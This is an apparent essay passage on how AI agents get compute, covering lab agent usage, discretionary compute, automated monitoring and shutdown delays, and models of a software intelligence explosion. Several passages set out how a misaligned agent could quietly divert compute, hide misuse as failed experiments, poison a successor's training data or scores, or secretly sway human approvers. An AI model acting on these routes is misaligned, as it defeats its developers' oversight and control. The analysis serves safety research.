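A partner also has good reason to check what the agent does, because the partner is legally responsible for it. During Project Vend, the agents were ready to agree on a price for onions months in advance, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The shopkeeper agent tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

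The arrangement gives the partner a lot of power over the agent. The money legally belongs to the partner, who can spend it on something else or close the account, and the agent cannot take the partner to court. But a partner who is making money will want the agent to continue, and may pay for more compute.

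## AI systems whose developers supply the computing

A human partner who pays the bills removes most of an agent's money problems, and an AI developer can offer more than any other partner. The weather agent works outside any developer, with $10,000 and an account that somebody else can close. The most capable AI systems run inside companies that own or rent the largest clusters of chips, often before outsiders have access to the systems, and the companies want the systems to use those chips.

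In September 2026 one of OpenAI's internal models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), about 10,000 coordinated agents ran for 88 hours and generated 130 billion tokens. At $100 per million tokens, roughly what Anthropic's attack on AES cost, that comes to $13 million, or 1,300 times the weather agent's budget, and the agents didn't have to earn or steal any of it.

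### How much work agents do inside the companies

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026. The company published the figure that September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the count covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so the total was probably higher. But some of the agents may have been idle. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that Claude sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a human to respond.

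If all 30,000 were busy and three could share a chip, as Kimi K3 agents can, they would fill 10,000 B300s, which would cost $2.6 million a day to rent at the November price.

OpenAI instead measures how long its agents run. It counts eight hours as one agent workday and compares the total with the workdays of its research staff, who include managers and infrastructure engineers. The agents' total was lower than the humans' until June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). By mid-August, the agents were running 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

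By October the figure was 5.7. Pistillo and colleagues also give this as a number per human workday, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) describes it as agent workdays per researcher per calendar day. If Infobae is right and researchers work five days a week, the number per human workday is closer to eight. Even so, 5.7 agent workdays are only about 46 hours of running time, slightly less than two agents running continuously for a day.

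On many tasks, an agent also gets less done in an hour than a researcher does. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimates that in October agents completed on their own 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight hours. Earlier in the year, more than half of the successes on the longer tasks had needed human intervention.

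At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth of tokens a day in October, about four times the level of mid-August. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 worth a day. A typical researcher's agents would therefore spend the weather agent's budget in about four days, and a heavy user's agents would spend it within half a day. OpenAI pays far less than the list price. If its costs resemble the estimate for Anthropic's Opus 5, $2,400 worth of tokens costs it about $165 in computing.

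Anthropic also reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means that Claude worked at level 4 of an automation scale developed by Epoch AI, completing most of a task from a general request while a human supervised. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, and at level 5 no human is involved. Anthropic examined internal work records, including Slack messages, and used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude had done. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

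When a company uses its own models to grade itself, outsiders have little chance of finding any mistakes. When METR examined Anthropic's progress for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent is too large for grading errors alone to explain, but the exact share is less certain.

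### Who decides how a laboratory uses its chips

A laboratory uses its chips to serve customers, test research ideas, train new models and run its own agents, and a chip-hour used for one of these is unavailable for the others. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an invented but plausible example of how a company might divide its compute. Research that makes models more capable takes 64 percent and serving customers takes about 21 percent. Checking for misuse takes 4 percent, research that does not affect capabilities takes another 4 percent, and the remaining 7 percent is idle.

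Real figures are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its 2024 research compute on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model, and 10 percent on final training runs. They also quote OpenAI as saying that the share of research compute used to run internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. Since a share can't exceed 100 percent, it must have started at 1 percent or less.

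OpenAI's researchers seem to think coding agents are worth the compute they use. The company asked staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute. The trade was hypothetical, and the survey covered only 101 people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report.

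People still make the largest decisions. OpenAI says that its staff set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and that very little of what its agents write is high-level planning. Pistillo and colleagues report that senior people, including chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees, make decisions such as whether to approve a costly training run. But agents start training runs on researchers' behalf, and OpenAI estimates that they succeed without help 35 percent of the time. It is unclear which decisions the companies have committed to leaving to people. Anthropic is considering a rule that humans must approve certain decisions, but hasn't said which ones.

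Human approval may also offer little protection if the agent wrote the proposal. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 percent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting. They suggest that companies mix deliberately flawed proposals with the real ones and report how many of the flawed ones the human approvers reject.

Apollo Research also wants companies to report discretionary compute, the compute that agents can use for experiments without asking anyone. An agent that may choose its own research questions can do little about them without chips. With a large allowance, it can run bigger experiments and start more helpers. Pistillo and colleagues contrast an agent that makes code run faster on a chip with an automated researcher that designs new models and the tests for them. If the automated researcher had goals its developer didn't intend,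 it could use its allowance to improve its hacking skills or to study designs that humans would find hard to monitor.

Small computing allowances can add up. A company might let each of 30,000 agents use 10 chip-hours a day without approval, which would cost about $110 a day per agent at November rents. One agent could do little with that, but together they could use 300,000 chip-hours a day, enough to keep 12,500 chips running around the clock. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want the figure to cover groups of agents that can coordinate, as well as single agents. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents can coordinate even when their developer believes they are isolated.

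An AI agent with too little discretionary compute to train its own successor might still influence one if it worked inside an AI laboratory. Agents there help to build new models as part of their assigned work. They write research code, filter training data and supply some of the scores used to train a new model to give good answers. An agent that wanted the next model to share its goals could try to distort the data or the scores in a training run that humans had already approved. It would need almost no compute of its own, because the company would be paying for the run. The hard part would be making the change without anyone noticing and having it survive the rest of the training.

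### How better models pay for more chips

An agent inside an AI company doesn't have to earn money directly, as an agent running a shop does, because the company sells the models the agent helps to build. In *The Work Now Within Reach*, an article on OpenAI's website, Friar (2026) describes a cycle in which better models open up new work for customers, and revenue from growing use pays for more research and infrastructure.

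In an October essay, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. One percent of that would cover a large cloud company's cost of owning about 50,000 B300 chips for a year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026.

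Part of the apparent speed-up in the cycle comes from adding together two companies that are growing at different rates. OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3-fold to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the combined growth rate moves towards 10-fold even if neither company is growing faster than before.

Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition for such a cycle to keep accelerating by itself. The condition uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. If *a* is the elasticity of a model's capability to training compute, and *b* is the elasticity of the company's revenue to capability, then 1 percent more training compute brings in about *a* × *b* percent more revenue.

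Suppose a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on new training compute. If *a* × *b* is 0.5, quadrupling its compute only doubles its revenue. It then adds chips twice as fast, but its stock is four times as large, so the growth rate of its compute halves. If *a* × *b* is more than 1, the growth rate rises as the company gets bigger.

Revenue can also buy data, or compute for finding better algorithms. With *d* as the elasticity of capability with respect to data, the full condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is

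core loop + *b* × (*a* + *d*) + research loop > 1

In the core loop, better AI finds better algorithms without any extra chips. In the research loop, revenue pays for experiments and automated researchers, which improve the algorithms. The terms are added together, so the total can exceed 1 even if each term is below 1. The rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues puts the core loop at about 0.6, so the other two terms would have to supply at least 0.4 for the total to reach 1.

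Nobody knows whether they do. Cunningham and colleagues list five more elasticities needed to find out, but leave the estimate for future work. They expect the economic loops to be slower than the core loop. Competition could also weaken these loops. Todd points out that competition from open models tends to hold prices below the value of the work. A better model might then bring in little extra revenue, which would make *b* small.

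Laboratories have to spend some of their revenue on the chips that serve customers. If that share stays the same every year, this spending slows the cycle without changing the condition. Laboratories also get most of the money they spend from outside investors, so one with a promising model can buy new chips before the model has many customers, as long as investors remain willing.

The cycle makes the company richer, but an AI system inside the company benefits only to the extent that it is given more chips. Still, the system doesn't need a bank account, a legal identity or customers of its own as long as its developer finds it useful. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI, and that with enough compute this could lead to a system that designs its own successor. The argument that an AI system couldn't afford the resources it needs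 is weak when a developer with billions of dollars to spend is working towards this.

### Access that a developer can withdraw

A defender of the resource argument can reply that the chips still belong to the developer, which can count how many an agent uses, give them to another team or take them back. Dean and Larsen propose that a company record every research job with its owner, the hours of chip time it used, and its code and data. The record would also link to the agent that started the job and to any agents the job started in turn, so an investigator could trace a suspicious experiment back through the chain of agents.

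Other teams' demand for chips can also constrain an AI system. On 7 August, for example, OpenAI restricted its Astra model because early evidence suggested that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the loss. These figures imply that the Astra class had held about a quarter of the chips. Researchers found other uses for most of the chips that Astra-class models lost, so a model trying to regain them would have had to displace other projects.

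A developer can also stop work altogether. After the July break-in, OpenAI shut down the service that its training runs depended on and paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. Developers like OpenAI supply more computing than a stolen cloud key could provide, but they can also shut off more of it at once than the key's owner could.

These controls are good evidence that developers supply computing conditionally, but they work only after somebody notices a problem. Anthropic's automated monitor checks every action by the agents on its main platform before it happens. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*, the monitor blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions in August, or about one in 47,000. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of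 them reach a human. Pistillo and colleagues point out that an incident with 5,000 flags would take years to review at this pace, though a company would presumably assign more people in an emergency.

Stopping an agent also takes time. In one incident that Pistillo and colleagues describe, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. An agent with 1,000 B300s could use about $30,000 of computing in that time at November rents, three times the weather agent's whole budget.

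Quiet misuse would be harder to detect. Diverting 1 percent of the work of 30,000 busy agents would be equivalent to having 300 agents work full time, on perhaps 100 chips. An outsider would pay about $26,000 a day for that much capacity. The company would get no unexpected bill, and each diverted job could look like another failed experiment. A log can show who started an experiment and how long it ran, but not whether the agent chose it for the company's benefit. Dean and Larsen themselves think that basic logging would fail against people determined to cheat. They estimate that extra checks could reduce the error to about 6 percent, which would still be 60,000 chips in a company with a million.

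Competition between teams for chips may restrain a model less than it seems to. If the teams all use copies of the same model, chips that one team loses may go to another copy, leaving the model's total computing almost unchanged. This matters only if the copies share a goal and can act on it together, and the evidence on whether they do is weak.

Withdrawing access also hurts the developer. Staff who would give up 30 percent of their compute to keep their agents for three months will not welcome a long shutdown, particularly if a rival's agents are still running. But OpenAI paused its training and let some work resume only under stricter controls, so companies will accept some delay after a serious incident, though they are less likely to do so after an ambiguous warning sign.

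The threat of losing its computing probably discourages a system from open misuse. A system with access to one of the world's largest clusters has little to gain from breaking into a cloud account, and it could lose that access if its developer found out. If it has long-term goals of its own, its best course may be to do useful work and ask for more chips. A system that fully shared its developer's aims would do the same. Good behaviour while the developer can still take the chips away is therefore weak evidence of how the system would behave if the developer no longer could.

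## Whether AI research can speed up on a fixed stock of chips

Even a large AI company can't get more chips quickly. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that "the compute we have today is a function of decisions I made in 2024," according to Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, a write-up of a podcast interview. He added that everyone in the industry now wished they had planned for twice as much. A laboratory that wants to speed up its research within a few months therefore has to rely mostly on better software.

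Better software might be enough to speed up AI research on a fixed stock of chips. If AI systems find algorithms that make AI more capable or let it run on less computing power, the same chips can do more research, which may turn up more algorithms. According to the experiment version of the resource argument, this cycle could not grow into a software intelligence explosion. The dispute is mainly about the extent to which more or better thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

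### A ceiling on the pace of research

Economists have a standard formula for how two inputs combine, which they usually apply to workers and machines. Tom Davidson applied it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

*Y* = [*aK*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*r*]^(1/*r*)

*Y* is the pace of progress in AI software, *K* is the compute available for research, and *L* is cognitive labour, the thinking that people and AI systems do. All three are scaled to equal 1 today. The weight *a*, between 0 and 1, reflects how much compute matters now, and *r* reflects how easily compute and labour can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *r*). When *r* is negative, the elasticity is below 1 and compute can become a bottleneck.

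Suppose *a* is 0.5, *r* is −0.2 and compute stays at 1, while cognitive labour grows a thousandfold. Since 1,000^(−0.2) is about 0.25, the bracket comes to 0.5 + 0.126 = 0.626. Raising that to the power of −5 gives about 10, so a thousand times the labour makes research about ten times as fast. Adding more labour shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves the first at 0.5, so even unlimited labour would make research at most 0.5^(−5), or 32, times as fast.

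The table shows the pace of research, as a multiple of the present pace, for other values of *r*.

| *r* | Elasticity of substitution | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

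Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, used this reasoning to argue against the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in a passage that Davidson quotes. Epoch knew of no good estimate of *r* for AI research, but pointed out that labour and capital complement each other in much of the economy. One study of American manufacturing put the elasticity at 0.7, which corresponds to an *r* of about −0.4. Epoch concluded that a bottleneck that strong would end the explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson wasn't sure how Epoch got that figure, but the table's ceiling of about 6 for that *r* shows the problem. The other economic estimates that Davidson had heard of range from −1.2 to −0.15, with ceilings from about 2 to about 100.

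A ceiling of 6 would still allow very fast progress for a while. But ideas also get harder to find, so each improvement takes more research than the last. Once the research effort stops growing, progress slows again.

Davidson defines a software intelligence explosion as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute in under a year from better software alone. If better algorithms now triple training efficiency each year, a gain of that size would take ten and a half years at the present pace, so research would have to run more than ten times as fast, on average, to achieve it in one year. That is impossible if research can speed up at most sixfold. With *r* at −0.2 it is just about possible, but laboratories would need over a thousand times the labour, and more as ideas got harder to find. If algorithms already improve tenfold a year, research only has to run five times as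 fast.

The ceiling also depends on *a*, which Davidson sets at 0.5 and treats as less important. If laboratories divide their budgets efficiently, *a* is the share of research spending that goes to compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate of about two-thirds. Using that value would lower the ceiling from 32 to less than 8 when *r* is −0.2, and from about 6 to less than 3 when *r* is −0.4.

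### Reasons to expect a higher ceiling

Davidson doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. The studies behind them typically cover changes in the ratio of labour to capital by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by a factor of thousands. Nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust the low ceilings, but the true ceiling could be higher or lower.

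Studies over longer periods tend to find weaker bottlenecks. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because extra workers at first have to share the existing machines, but over the years firms invent methods that make better use of them. Davidson argues that AI systems that think very fast could reorganise research in days or weeks. But they would still have to find out which new methods worked, which might take some of the scarce compute.

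The factory figures also describe what happens when a firm hires more workers rather than smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey in which the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was six times as fast. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but a speed-up is plausible because better researchers waste fewer chip-hours on bad ideas.

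Davidson next argues that experiments need less computing as algorithms improve. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can use the same chips to run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. If each takes 1 percent of a laboratory's compute, the laboratory can run only a hundred at a time, however good its algorithms are. More efficient algorithms make each experiment more informative, but they also make the best models more capable, so an experiment must produce a more capable model to count as near the frontier.

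Davidson answers that researchers may be able to predict the results of large runs from much smaller ones. Davidson also points out that over the previous decade the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. This is fairly strong evidence that progress doesn't need a fixed number of such experiments. The evidence would be weaker if the leading laboratories had also gained a growing share of the world's chips, because each of them might then have run as many near-frontier experiments as before.

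Another of Davidson's arguments starts from the ceiling on how fast research could go. If trillions of superintelligent researchers arrived at today's laboratories, they could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early, run smaller ones and improve every layer of the software. Davidson finds it implausible that research would then be less than 10 times as fast, and somewhat implausible that it would be less than 30 times as fast. On that basis, *r* most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. This is an intuition informed by conversations with AI researchers, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could believe in a lower ceiling.

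Finally, the formula treats research as a single process limited by its weakest part, but there may be several separate routes to better AI. Researchers might extrapolate from small tests, use models to produce training data for their successors, or write software that helps existing models plan and use tools. A shortage of compute would block progress only if it blocked all of these routes. This seems the most important of Davidson's replies because it is an objection to the form of the formula itself.

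Any one way of speeding up research can also reach a limit, though. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits progress. For example, if a program already uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum speed, its efficiency can at most double. And if two steps of a process use equal resources, reducing one step's use to zero only halves the total.

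Davidson repeats a more fundamental criticism of the formula, which appears to come from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. When *r* is negative, the formula implies that even infinite labour can't push research past the ceiling. But an unlimited number of AI minds could do all of an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, without a computer to run it. Labour can therefore replace compute completely in principle, so the formula must be wrong in the extreme case. Davidson calls this a toy example. On a fixed stock of chips, it would use more compute than it saved, because the AI minds run on chips too, and a model uses far more operations to multiply two numbers by thinking than a chip does to multiply them directly.

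Davidson very tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, by the 100,000-fold definition, at 10 to 40 percent, taking compute bottlenecks into account. Davidson thinks values of *r* between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold, so a bottleneck would probably not matter in the early stages. In the table, however, research is already three times as fast with *r* at 0 as with *r* at −0.2 when labour has grown only 1,000-fold.

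### What laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research directly rather than borrow numbers from factories. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. There are 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

Their method relies on changes in prices. If researchers' wages rise relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that can easily replace one with the other will buy more compute for each researcher. The estimated relationship is

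ln(research compute per worker) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor was 2.58, well above 1. When wages rose 10 percent relative to the price of compute, laboratories used about 28 percent more compute per worker. If that estimate is right, a shortage of compute would not by itself prevent a software intelligence explosion.

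Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation, replacing raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, which they calculated by dividing research compute by the compute used to train the laboratory's models. They estimated an elasticity of −0.10. Their theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that hiring more researchers achieves nothing unless the laboratory can also run more of these large experiments.

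The two results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Each operation on a chip became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories moved their spending towards compute, as they would if it were a good substitute for researchers. But the best models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if they couldn't do without them, so the same spending pattern fits both views.

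When the elasticity is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. If they did, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. When the elasticity is above 1, progress can keep accelerating as long as AI research yields improvements faster than new ideas get harder to find.

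The data are too weak to choose between the two results. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024.

That assumption weakens the second result most, because it gives every laboratory the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year. This makes it hard to trust an estimate of how laboratories respond when that number changes. The ratio itself may also be wrong. The estimate mentioned earlier, that about 90 percent of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went on experiments and other unreleased training, implies nine to one rather than one to three, though the two sources may define research compute differently. A wrong ratio would do no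 harm if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

An experiment inside an AI laboratory could give a much better answer. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, perhaps using AI agents as the extra labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. In answer to a related question, OpenAI's staff said they would give up 30 percent of their team's compute to keep their coding agents. This suggests that agents can replace some experiments, but not that a thousand times as many agents could replace most of them.

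### Automated researchers on a fixed number of chips

Automated researchers also need chips, so their supply might not grow fast enough even if experiments never ran short. Many earlier models of AI progress assume that enough weak researchers can match any strong one. Tadepalli, who studies this part of the problem, objects that if that were true, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

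In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that all have to be done. Capability is the share of those tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of inference compute on the tasks it can do. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI needs almost no compute for its tasks, but progress has to wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI has to spread the same chips over more tasks, with less compute for each.

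Tadepalli expresses each requirement as a return on research, which has to be greater than 1. At exactly 1, doubling the total research done so far doubles efficiency, which is just enough to sustain the next doubling. The efficiency return is

growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research effort = 0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

These are continuous growth rates, so efficiency rises about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of staff at leading laboratories, a proxy for research effort, rises about 2.4-fold.

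The capability return is 3.45, which leaves much more room for error. Its main input is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Since 2023 the time horizon of the best models has doubled about every 131 days, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of that growth to software. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the research work that only people could do before. That estimate relies on a sample of 96 tasks, only 15 of which take longer than four hours. Including tasks of one to four hours in the calculation would cut the capability return to about 1.4, which is still enough.

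To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for each input. In 49 percent of them, both returns were greater than 1, which counts as an explosion. In 37 percent only the capability return was high enough, in 7 percent only the efficiency return was, and in the remaining 7 percent neither was. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. A more robust finding is that efficiency is the more likely obstacle. It had the lower return in 80 percent of the simulations.

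The model leaves out experimental compute. Its chips only run automated researchers, so the 49 percent applies only if those researchers never have to wait for an experiment. Tadepalli cites a calculation that counts experimental compute as part of research effort, which allows a rough adjustment. Growth in effort rises from 0.86 to 1.15, and the efficiency return falls to 0.80, too low for an explosion. But Tadepalli uses 1.15 only as the top of the range for growth in effort.

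Some of the model's other simplifications make an explosion look less likely. Tadepalli assumes that people must always do some of the research and notes that the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman judgement about which ideas to pursue.

### How fast algorithms improve

How fast AI gets more efficient matters more than any other factor in Tadepalli's simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of this rate vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

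| What the estimate measures | Improvement per year | Cited by |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed level, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | Tadepalli |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed level | 2.5-fold | Tadepalli |
| Cost of running open-weight models at a fixed score on science questions, adjusted for better hardware | 3.2-fold | Tadepalli |
| All the algorithmic improvements in making a model (two estimates) | 3.5-fold and 10-fold | Cunningham and colleagues |
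| Training improvements that help at any scale, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | Tadepalli |

The last row comes from a study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of model size. The rest came from changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run.

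This could be a serious obstacle even for a system that could invent algorithms without running any experiments. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate it with an extreme case:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

*A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Better algorithms increase capability only while *A* is smaller than *T*. After that, they add nothing until somebody buys more chips.

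Cunningham and colleagues also offer an explanation that would make a fixed stock of chips less of a limit. Researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected more chips each year and looked for methods that would use them. With a fixed stock, they might have looked for methods that suit small training runs, as university laboratories do. Pichai made a similar point in the Big Technology interview, saying that limits on compute can inspire more efficient algorithms. The historical record can't be used to test this explanation, because the leading laboratories' compute has kept growing.

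### How much each better model speeds up research

A different way to look for an explosion is to ask whether each new model speeds up research enough to produce the next one sooner. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In their model, progress accelerates by itself if

return on research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from better algorithms > 1

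They put the return on research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both been roughly tripling each year. They estimate the last term at 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. The middle term therefore has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model that scores one point higher has to make research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15 percent.

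The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. Reaching the 15 percent threshold would have required about a ninefold gain.

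Even the 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and they cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Research also speeds up less than the people doing it, because part of the work is running experiments.

But 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful. If the whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 of the 16 points, the gain would be 19 percent per point, well above the threshold. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms improve. If efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, the return on research doubles and the threshold falls to about 7 percent. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet accelerating by itself, but could soon start to. That seems right, although the estimate is too close to the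 threshold to be confident even about the present.

An experiment by METR suggests a limit to what running more AI agents can achieve. METR had an agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. Human contributors need about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 percent improvement. The agent's first improvements cost much less, but it made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. The result comes from a single run, and a better model might get further before it stalls. If the pattern is typical, though, a laboratory that runs ten times as many copies of the same model may gain little from the extra copies.

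Cunningham and colleagues add that an acceleration might be narrow. AI could become much better at work that a computer can check automatically, including the search for faster algorithms, while improving slowly at other things. The cycle would then speed up without an equal improvement in what AI can do in the rest of the economy.

### What the laboratories report

Google DeepMind has published some of the most direct evidence on whether its own research is speeding up. Its October 2026 safety report on the Gemini 4 Argon model found no significant overall acceleration of AI research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), a Russian news article, describes the evidence. AI wrote more than 75 percent of the company's production code, but people still had to revise about 88 percent of the changes. Engineers handed 11.9 percent of code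 changes over completely to agents in September, up from 7.5 percent in April.

The report draws on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists, and on an internal index built from 92 tests. Since the start of April, the index had risen by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before. That is about 30 percent faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a real speed-up of that size could easily go undetected in about six months of data. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

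Writing code was also not the main thing holding research back. People still chose the directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training. Much the same seems to be true at Anthropic. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the code each engineer there contributed per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but even Anthropic's own staff put their productivity gain at only half that.

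Six weeks after the Argon report, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more confident. In a *Financial Times* interview, he attributed the faster pace of development to recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps to build its successors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). Mathur's *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (2026) reports him as saying that RSI was driving the recent leap in the models' abilities. The interview gave no figure for the size of the effect, according to *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026), from the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk.

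Other statements from Google vary just as much. In September, the company said AI agents working in long loops had "further accelerated" its Gemini 3.8 model, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). In October, co-founder Sergey Brin said Google was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", while Pichai said it was "pretty far from the end state of RSI". Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google* reports both remarks.

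These statements can all be true, because people use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from coding agents to AI that designs its successor alone. AI can also contribute a lot to each new model without speeding up progress, if improvements get harder to find at the same rate. Or the speed-up may have come after DeepMind collected its data, since DeepMind released three more Gemini 4 models in the weeks after Argon. The October report is better evidence than the interview for the period it covers, because it contains measurements. Laboratories may also differ, since METR concluded that AI accounted for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

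None of these reports can show what would happen on a fixed stock of chips. Google's models improved in a year when its parent company, Alphabet, expected to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects, so it's hard to separate the effects of better software and more hardware. A DeepMind research leader quoted in the Russian article suggested that a more useful sign of accelerating self-improvement would be when a team that refines new models stops asking for raw chips and asks for a larger allowance of Argon instead. Such a team would be choosing more AI labour over more experiments, which is the trade-off that the elasticity of substitution measures.

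## How fast chips, power and capital can grow

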